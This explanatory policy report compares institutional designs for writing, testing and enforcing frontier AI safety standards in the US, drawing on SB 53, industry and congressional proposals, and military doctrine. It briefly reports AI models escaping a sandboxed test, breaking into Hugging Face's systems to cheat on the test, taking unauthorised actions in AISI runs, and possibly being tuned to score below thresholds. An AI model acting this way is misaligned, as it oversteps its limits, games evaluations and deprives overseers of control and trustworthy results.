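# One Body or Several: Who Should Write, Test and Maintain AI Safety Standards

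## What safety standards and doctrine are, and the jobs involved in making them

AI safety standards are written requirements meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some apply to the systems, such as a test that a model must pass before release, and others apply to the companies that build them, such as a requirement to have a plan for emergencies. Companies, private standards committees, government agencies and legislatures all write these requirements. In 2026, much of their attention went to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Who decides which models count is part of the dispute. Doctrine, a term borrowed from the armed forces, is guidance on how to act. Somebody has to write, test and approve these documents, make sure people follow them, and correct them when they prove wrong. One authority can do all of this, or several bodies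 can share the work and check each other.

### Standards and doctrine

A standard is a written, checkable statement of what a product, a test or an organisation must satisfy. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes it binding. Standards professionals use a narrower definition. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", for common and repeated use. Taken strictly, that would exclude a rule that one agency issues on its own authority, however precise. Discussions of AI rarely use the strict definition. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, warns that people often mean different things by the word. In its own classification, which ranges from shared terminology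 to testing and performance, safety thresholds for frontier models fall under testing.

Such a threshold might apply to agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. Suppose a standard prescribes 500 runs of a fixed set of tasks inside a sealed test environment, and fails any model that reaches an outside system in more than five runs. Two laboratories can run that test and compare their verdicts. A usable standard has to fix the test conditions as well as the pass mark. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models but does not regulate them, recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. The same agents might do much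 better with the safeguards on.

Doctrine is an organisation's authoritative written guidance on how to act, which it expects its members to follow with judgment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development System* (2020), which governs how the US armed forces write theirs, defines doctrine as official advice that commanders should follow unless they determine that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. It treats a gap that only words like "shall" and "must" would fill as mainly a matter for policy. The nearest AI example is guidance on what staff do when an agent breaks its limits, such as the ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). Strictly, those practices become doctrine only when a company adopts them for its own staff. The White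 House has used the word more loosely. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), called for adding AI incidents to "existing incident response doctrine".

Standards and doctrine can cover the same subject. "Name a person who can shut down any agent, and rehearse the shutdown every six months" is a standard, because an inspector can ask for the name and the rehearsal records. "Pause other agents that may share the fault" is doctrine, because an engineer has to decide which agents those are, and a colleague could decide differently without necessarily violating the doctrine.

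### Six jobs, and one rule that passes through them

| Job | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Drafting | The wording: who must do what, and by when |
| Testing the draft | Whether the wording works when people use it |
| Approving | Whether the draft takes effect, and with what force |
| Checking compliance | Whether a given company or product meets the rule; the trade's term is conformity assessment |
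| Enforcing | What happens to a company that does not meet it |
| Revising | When the wording changes, and who may change it |

A simple rule might require developers to report an agent that acts outside its permissions. California has something close to this in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026.

The drafters of such a rule must decide what counts as a breach, who reports it, to whom and how fast. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, such as death or injury caused by loss of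 control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

An agent can far exceed its permissions without meeting any of those descriptions. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* recounts an episode that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models found an unknown flaw in a server, reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would let them cheat on the test. The three-agency guidance would class this as a "control incident",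 because its definition covers significant uninstructed actions that breach explicit or implicit limits. Whether SB 53 obliged OpenAI to report it is much less clear, and according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold that would cover such hackings. Wider wording can also make inspection harder, because an inspector will struggle to check a breach of an implicit limit that nobody wrote down.

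Drafters commonly invite comments before they finish. In November 2026 CAISSI, the AI testing and standards centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did so for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how far AI adds to what people can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's official term for AI since an executive order earlier that year.) Comments give drafters opinions of the text, but testing it requires people to apply it. For the reporting rule, a tester could give the draft and the records of AISI's July runs to safety staff at several companies and compare what they file. The ten runs contained 19 unauthorised actions. Some staff might file 19 reports, others ten, and others a single report on the whole exercise, which would show the drafters that they had forgotten to define what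 counts as one incident. If one company built the agent and another was running it, a rehearsal might also show each waiting for the other to report. Such confusion is plausible, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also has tabletop exercises in mind, in which staff talk through an invented incident.

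California's draft became law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill by the same senator. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) traces the new bill's basis to a group of experts whom Newsom convened after the veto, so he helped shape the replacement for a draft he had rejected. Approving a voluntary standard may require only a committee vote or an agency's decision to publish. The text may be just as good, but nobody has to follow it until a law, contract or regulator adopts it.

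The Office of Emergency Services does the checking. It must review the reports that developers submit and may review reports from the public. This works poorly for incidents that a company misses or keeps to itself. To find those, a checker needs the company's logs or an employee willing to talk, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the office does its job, because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the office's yearly summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymised.

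The office cannot fine anyone. The state's Attorney General handles enforcement and can sue for up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duty to report covers every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. A smaller company may therefore be required to report but not face that penalty if it fails to.

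SB 53 has an obvious gap in its provisions for revision. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not require the department to review the definition of an incident, which the 2026 hackings called into question. Others have proposed changes to the law that only the Legislature can make. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law's monitoring duties, and a panel that Newsom convened recommended in November that companies report more kinds of incident, and within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

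### One body, or three ways of sharing the work

In the single-body model, one authority drafts, tests, approves and maintains the rules. A national AI agency, for example, might write the reporting rule, test it with developers, issue it and rewrite it after the first bad year, all under one director. The agency might also inspect and punish, though under this model it could leave enforcement to the courts.

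In the distributed model, several bodies share the work, which they can do in three ways. With separated functions, different bodies do different jobs on the same rule. For California's reporting duty, the Legislature wrote the rule, an emergency office reads the reports, and the Attorney General sues over violations. The November recommendations would go further. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would issue mandatory standards and licensed private organisations would turn them into test procedures.

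Parallel bodies do the same job independently, as rivals or as backups. SB 813, a 2026 California law, creates a framework for private assessors called independent verification organisations. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes them as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. If the state approves several, they will compete for the same work. Two offices serving as backups would each read the same incident report and reach a conclusion before seeing the other's.

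Work can also divide by jurisdiction, with each government making rules for its own territory. Illinois and New York have laws similar to California's SB 53, so a developer may have to file several reports, on several forms, about one escaped agent. To reduce this overlap, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal text then complies with California's law if it does so, and violates that law if it doesn't. Federal guidance that is not otherwise binding could therefore become enforceable under California law against developers that declare they will follow it.

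These arrangements can be combined freely, so calling a whole system "centralised" tells us little about it. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, points out that the choice of whether to centralise arises at every level, from a possible world agency down to a company deciding whether to keep its AI auditors in one central team. He treats the strictness of monitoring and enforcement as a separate matter. His example of centralisation is the European Union, whose AI Act applies one set of requirements to every member state. Yet separate European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards meant to support that Act, and the EU's AI Office oversees the process. The US armed forces centralise approval. Cyber Command develops joint doctrine for cyberspace, but the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs or one director on the Joint Staff approves every joint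 publication.

The reasons for centralising also differ from job to job. The case for having one body write the reporting rule is fairly strong, because incident counts made under two definitions cannot be added together. The case for having one body do the checking is weaker, because ten inspectors can apply the same definition as well as one can, provided somebody compares their results. Two enforcers may both punish the same failure, or each may leave it to the other. Whoever revises the rule needs to see the reports, so there is reason to keep revising the rule and collecting the reports close together, even if the other jobs are separate.

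### What is at stake

Expertise is the most practical of the three concerns. A single body can bring together the few people able to judge why an agent broke its limits, whereas several bodies would compete for them and each end up with too few. But a bank, a hospital and an AI laboratory know different things about what an agent must never touch, and one body's staff is unlikely to know all of them. Wider participation does not necessarily bring more expertise, however. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* rates a small group of allied countries high on expertise and low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive committee the reverse, though these ratings are the paper's judgments rather than measurements.

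A single body makes accountability clearer because legislators, courts and the public know whom to blame when a rule fails. But it may also be able to hide mistakes that other bodies could expose. Both arguments apply to California. If a serious escape went unreported there, the fault might lie with a narrow definition, an emergency office that did not look or an Attorney General who did not sue, and those responsible for each could blame the others. But the Attorney General can also act when the emergency office has been slow.

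A single authority can act quickly in an emergency, while dividing power among several bodies makes it harder for anyone to seize control of the whole system. The danger is capture, in which a rule-maker comes to serve the companies it is meant to constrain, or one political patron, instead of the public. Schiff, summarising earlier work on AI governance, lists lower cost and easier coordination among the advantages of central institutions, and less vulnerability to failure or capture among those of decentralised ones. That protection against capture depends on the bodies actually being independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, so that the companies will go on working with them. Ten auditors under that pressure may be no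 harder to capture than one. One of the November recommendations is that California consider assigning auditors to companies itself, which would ease the pressure and give the state more power.

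## The institutions proposed for frontier AI in the United States

By early December 2026 the United States had a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, three serious bills in Congress and a plan for a private standards body. It had no federal law on who should write safety standards for frontier models or check that developers follow them. Much of the debate was about which existing regulator to copy. A co-founder of Google DeepMind favoured the one that oversees stockbrokers, and the head of Anthropic favoured the one that certifies aircraft.

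### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government regulator. FINRA's regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so an expelled firm can no longer do most of its business.

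FINRA's members fund it through charges on their revenue, registered staff and trades. Its board includes both industry representatives and outsiders, known as public governors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), note that the public governors must outnumber the industry representatives. They add that this protection can weaken over time as public governors acquire conflicts of interest.

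FINRA's staff draft a rule, often after asking members for comments, and the board votes on it. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it, takes further comments and decides whether to approve it. That decision can take up to 240 days from publication. Some smaller changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and practices. If they find a violation, FINRA can bring a case before one of its own hearing panels, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar a person from the industry. The accused can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA is therefore close to a single body that writes and revises rules, inspects firms and punishes violations, except that the SEC, a government agency, can reject its rules and overturn its penalties.

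FINRA's record on enforcement is disputed. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes a former FINRA enforcement chief who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. He also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so for high-risk firms. SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in the matter because it advises law firms that litigate securities cases, but the absence of any restricted firms is still hard to dismiss.

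### Hassabis's Standards Body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create a Standards Body for frontier AI. It could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire scarce specialists and pay for a great deal of computing power.

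The Standards Body would draft the tests. They would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and some would check for deception or for attempts by an agent to get around its safeguards. At first the body would write them in consultation with the laboratories whose models it tests. Later, with more expertise, it would write held-out tests, which developers cannot see and so cannot train their models to pass. It would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and models that fall short would be exempt.

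Checking would be voluntary at first. Laboratories would share a model with the body up to 30 days before release, and federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests that bear on national security. Hassabis's text makes 30 days the maximum, but Kahn reports it as the minimum. A laboratory that shared its model two days before release would comply with Hassabis's version but not with Kahn's.

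Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis does not say who would decide this, or by what date. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but that the plan needed a clear path to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards.

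The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and retire those that models had outgrown, whereas California's SB 53 requires a review of its main definitions only once a year. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, though this would invite complaints about a cartel.

Hassabis expects laboratories to want the "Frontier Lab" label for its prestige, and they may well want it while it carries few obligations. But when the label brings a mandatory test and a possible ban from the market, a developer might prefer its model to score just below the benchmark threshold. The body would then need a way to tell a weak model from a strong one that its developer had tuned to score low.

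### The administration's plan and SAFA

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. According to Kahn's summary of that report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and the SEC would oversee the new body. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That authority concerns the securities industry, however, so Congress would probably have had to extend it before an AI body could compel compliance.

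SEC oversight would also fit poorly with quarterly tests. If every new test counted as a rule change, the SEC could take up to 240 days to approve a test that the body meant to replace after 90. The SEC also publishes proposed rules for comment, which would defeat the purpose of a held-out test. FINRA avoids this second problem in its licensing exams for brokers by filing a public outline of each exam and keeping the questions confidential. Similarly, the SEC could approve what an AI body's tests must measure and leave their contents to the body.

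The plan stalled before anyone had to settle such details. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without the government. Citing that report, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account of the same report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, since the executives' opposition could easily have reduced support for the order in the White House. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further.

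The proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), did not yet exist when the report appeared. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator described it as launched in October, but established outlets had reported only a plan, and there was no reliable report of a launch by early December.

SAFA would do much of the drafting. According to 李, it would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and spell out what the laboratories' voluntary promises require in practice. It would also support outside testing of models before release, certify auditors, and set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISSI, the federal testing centre (called CAISI until autumn 2026), already does some of that work,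 but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that some in the industry doubt the centre has the expertise and funding to keep up.

SAFA's planners took FINRA as their model but would leave out the two features that give FINRA its force: a legal requirement to join, and a government agency that approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined, as Stan notes, and the working group had not settled how membership would work. A developer that disliked a rule might stay out. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, according to ETV Bharat, and 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta's models or most open-source ones in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA will become a barrier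 to entry for competitors who had no say in its rules.

### Three functions with separate funding

Nguyen and colleagues responded to Hassabis and the administration within ten days. They know the agencies involved, since Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. They think a body based on FINRA could work, but that its success will depend on who pays for which part of the work, which they consider a harder question than what form the institution should take.

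They would split that work in three from the start. The people who write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would take no money from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. One possible pairing is RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that specialises in civil rights.

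In the earlier example, a model passes the test if it reaches an outside system in at most five of 500 runs. The specification would fix those numbers and define what counts as an outside system. The infrastructure would be the sealed environment and the software that logs what the model does. The evaluators would run the model and report how often it reached an outside system. Several evaluators could use the same environment, which would make their results comparable.

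This arrangement keeps company money away from the definition of safety, where it could do the most harm, but it may not keep company influence out entirely. If laboratories pay for the logging software and their engineers write it, any escape route the software does not record will be missing from every evaluator's results, however strict the specification. The specification writers would therefore need the power to inspect the infrastructure and demand changes to it.

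The proposal is least definite about who would pay the evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Yet they also want frontier companies to make multi-year financial commitments and tie them to model access, including access to models used only internally. A company then could not quietly withdraw the money or the access after a bad result. This suggests that some company money would still reach the evaluators, with the length of the commitment as the main protection.

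In the same essay, Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Hassabis's proposal for a body that would pass or fail individual models shortly before release. They argue that the science of measurement is too immature for this and that models change too quickly between measurements. They would instead certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and place only provisional confidence in early results. They also want rules for handling secret findings in place before there are any. A small group within the intelligence agencies would share information about threats with the test designers but would not write the tests. The body would publish only unclassified ratings and share other findings only with the laboratory or with officials who have clearance. The essay doesn't specify who would give final approval to the specifications or have the power to stop a release, so its plan for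 drafting and checking would still need a regulator.

### Amodei's aviation model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would give that regulator more power than Hassabis would, and sooner. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed. He wants regulation modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas.

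In Amodei's essay, either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run the tests (the FAA delegates much of its certification work), and only the power to block a model would have to belong to the government. The private testers would apply "certain standards", but Amodei does not say who would write them or how often they would change. He asks for protection against political favouritism, because an official who can block any model could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarised the proposal more narrowly, as a federal agency that can block a model from its first day.

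OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the main difference as the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's evaluator would not have.

Anthropic's position has shifted since June. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main provisions. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable,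 imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

That is a much higher bar than the "unacceptable risks" of the June essay. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had supported since June.

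Amodei asked for more in another outline, published at the end of November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. These measures address a weakness of testing a model just before release, when a laboratory may already have been using it for months. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's models did their damage during an internal test.

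### The June order and the accord

The federal government already had a voluntary form of review before release, under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. In August, a group of senators complained to the administration that many questions about how the review would work remained open, and called for a framework in law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This falls short of a ban on licensing, because officials can still use their powers under other laws. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has used such powers and that its steps since April amount to licensing in practice. Axios counts two occasions in the summer of 2026 when the federal government restricted or delayed access to frontier models, one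 involving Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and calls this "improvised regulation". A company facing such an intervention has no published standard to meet, so it cannot know in advance what would satisfy the officials.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team and then an external auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.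 Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will write the standards they must follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

The administration and the companies set dates for these commitments at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

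The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. The standards will also be internal to each company, so unless the companies coordinate, six auditors may check six different sets of promises, and the public will learn little from a clean report on one company about how it compares with another. SAFA's planned system for certifying auditors would help with this but is unlikely to be working by the deadline.

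### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would put the Commerce Department in charge. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that in all three, a new regulator in the department would set up a system of evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who writes the standards and who does the testing.

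Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the proposals, in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could write rules, receive incident reports, and license independent verification organisations, like those in California's SB 813. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that developers write. Companies would therefore still decide much of the detail, under a general duty to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, likes that the bill fixes no testing method in law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier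 whose work proved unreliable.

The bill's incident definition would cover more events than California's. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists harm as only one of four triggers. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control would count even without injury or damage. Developers would have 72 hours to report, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies they assess.

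However, the government could intervene only late. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even Fathom, which supports the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing Trahan's office, that under the July package federal law would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place. It also contains no binding federal safety standards, an approach Hashim and colleagues consider the loosest of the three.

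Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers but adds a licensing requirement. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would have to decide on every such model, including those nobody had complained about. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

The SAFE AI Act would give most of the work to the government, which would set the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. The bill's sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They have published a discussion draft, following an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary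 could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The federal testing centre could limit how fast a company's models become more capable, and could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give courts a role in enforcement alongside the Commerce Department.

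The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the single-body model. One drawback of building such a body from nothing is delay. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the bill's biggest problem. A law that relied on existing verifiers might start sooner, if there were enough competent ones. None of the three proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

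### The designs compared

| Design | Writes the standards | Makes them binding | Checks compliance | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (for comparison) | FINRA | SEC approval; compulsory membership | FINRA's examiners | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and courts |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body, at first in consultation with laboratories | Voluntary, later a condition of US deployment | The body, federal agencies and outside auditors | Loss of access to the US market, once mandatory |
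| Amodei's June proposal | Left open | Law | A federal agency or authorised private testers | Government can block or reverse a release |
| SAFA, as planned | SAFA | Agreement among companies | Outside testers and certified auditors, perhaps SAFA too | Undefined |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A group with no industry funding | Left open | Public-interest evaluators using shared infrastructure | Left open |
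| White House accord | The companies | Nothing | Internal teams and external auditors | Each company's board |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Under Secretary sets minimums; companies write their own frameworks | Law | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Department, through orders and penalties |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Law | Private verifiers | Refusal of a licence |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Law | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary; liability in court |

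The administration's version of FINRA has no row because little about it became public beyond SEC oversight.

The table also omits testing a draft standard and revising it, which get much less attention in these proposals than the power to block a model. Hassabis comes closest to providing for a trial, since his tests would be voluntary before they became mandatory. The FRONTIER Act's rules would go through public comment, which does not replace a trial. Hassabis also gives the most specific schedule for revision, which is quarterly. The FRONTIER Act instead lets each verifier change its methods without waiting for a new rule. This is quick, but two verifiers could then reach opposite verdicts on the same model because their tests had diverged, and the Under Secretary would have to determine whether the model or the method was at fault.

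## How armed forces write doctrine under one authority

The US armed forces have written their shared doctrine under one authority since 1986. This "joint" doctrine covers operations in which several services fight together. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is responsible for all of it. The Chairman's staff decide who drafts a text, set the schedule, break ties and sign the result. But the services and the major commands do much of the writing and can contest any part of it.

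### What the Goldwater-Nichols Act changed

Before 1986 no single person or office had overall responsibility for joint doctrine. The Joint Chiefs acted as a committee, and every member except the Chairman also headed a service. In practice they looked for wording that all could accept, which gave each service something close to a veto. General David Jones, Chairman until 1982, complained publicly that this system produced slow and diluted advice. Two services could settle a dispute between themselves, as the Army and Air Force did in 1984 with 31 agreed initiatives, but the agreement did not bind the others.

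Reformers pointed to two operations. In 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran ended in a collision in the desert that killed eight servicemen. The units came from several services and had never rehearsed the whole mission together. During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, some Army units could not radio the Navy ships supporting them. Doctrine was only part of the problem in both cases, since it could not have fixed faults such as incompatible radios.

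The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser to the President, a role the Joint Chiefs had previously held as a group. It also made the Chairman responsible for developing doctrine for the joint employment of the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs still cite that part of the law as the basis for their current doctrine instruction, issued in November 2025. The heads of the services could still give their views on a text, but they could no longer block it just by withholding agreement.

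The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5120.02C* (2012), an earlier version of that instruction, reserves the name "joint publication" for texts that the Chairman approves. Two services can write guidance together, but they must call it "multi-Service". If a joint publication conflicts with a service's own manual, the joint publication normally takes precedence.

Joint Pub 1, the top publication in the joint doctrine series, first appeared in November 1991, months after the fighting in the Gulf War ended. Joint doctrine can therefore explain only a little of the success in that war, which supporters of the Act often credit to the Act.

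### From proposal to signature

The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) sets out the procedure for writing joint doctrine. A doctrine division in J-7, the Joint Staff's directorate for joint force development, runs the process. The voting members are the Joint Staff, the services, the combatant commands (which direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace) and the National Guard Bureau.

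Suppose Cyber Command thinks joint doctrine has too little on AI agents that defend military networks. It would submit a proposal describing the gap, endorsed by a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank. The doctrine division would check the proposal and could send it back for more detail. Cyber Command would then present it at a planning conference, usually held twice a year, where the voting members would decide whether to recommend it. The director of J-7 makes the final decision on new publications and can also order one without a proposal.

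The next step is the programme directive, a memo that sets the scope, table of contents and deadlines before anyone starts writing, and names who is responsible. The doctrine division chooses a lead agent, the main author, for its expertise and available staff. In this example that would probably be Cyber Command. A directorate of the Joint Staff acts as sponsor and makes sure the text fits the Chairman's policies. The division can add a technical reviewer, such as the National Security Agency (NSA). Members have 28 days to comment on the directive, so the Navy could object to the publication's scope before Cyber Command had spent months drafting it.

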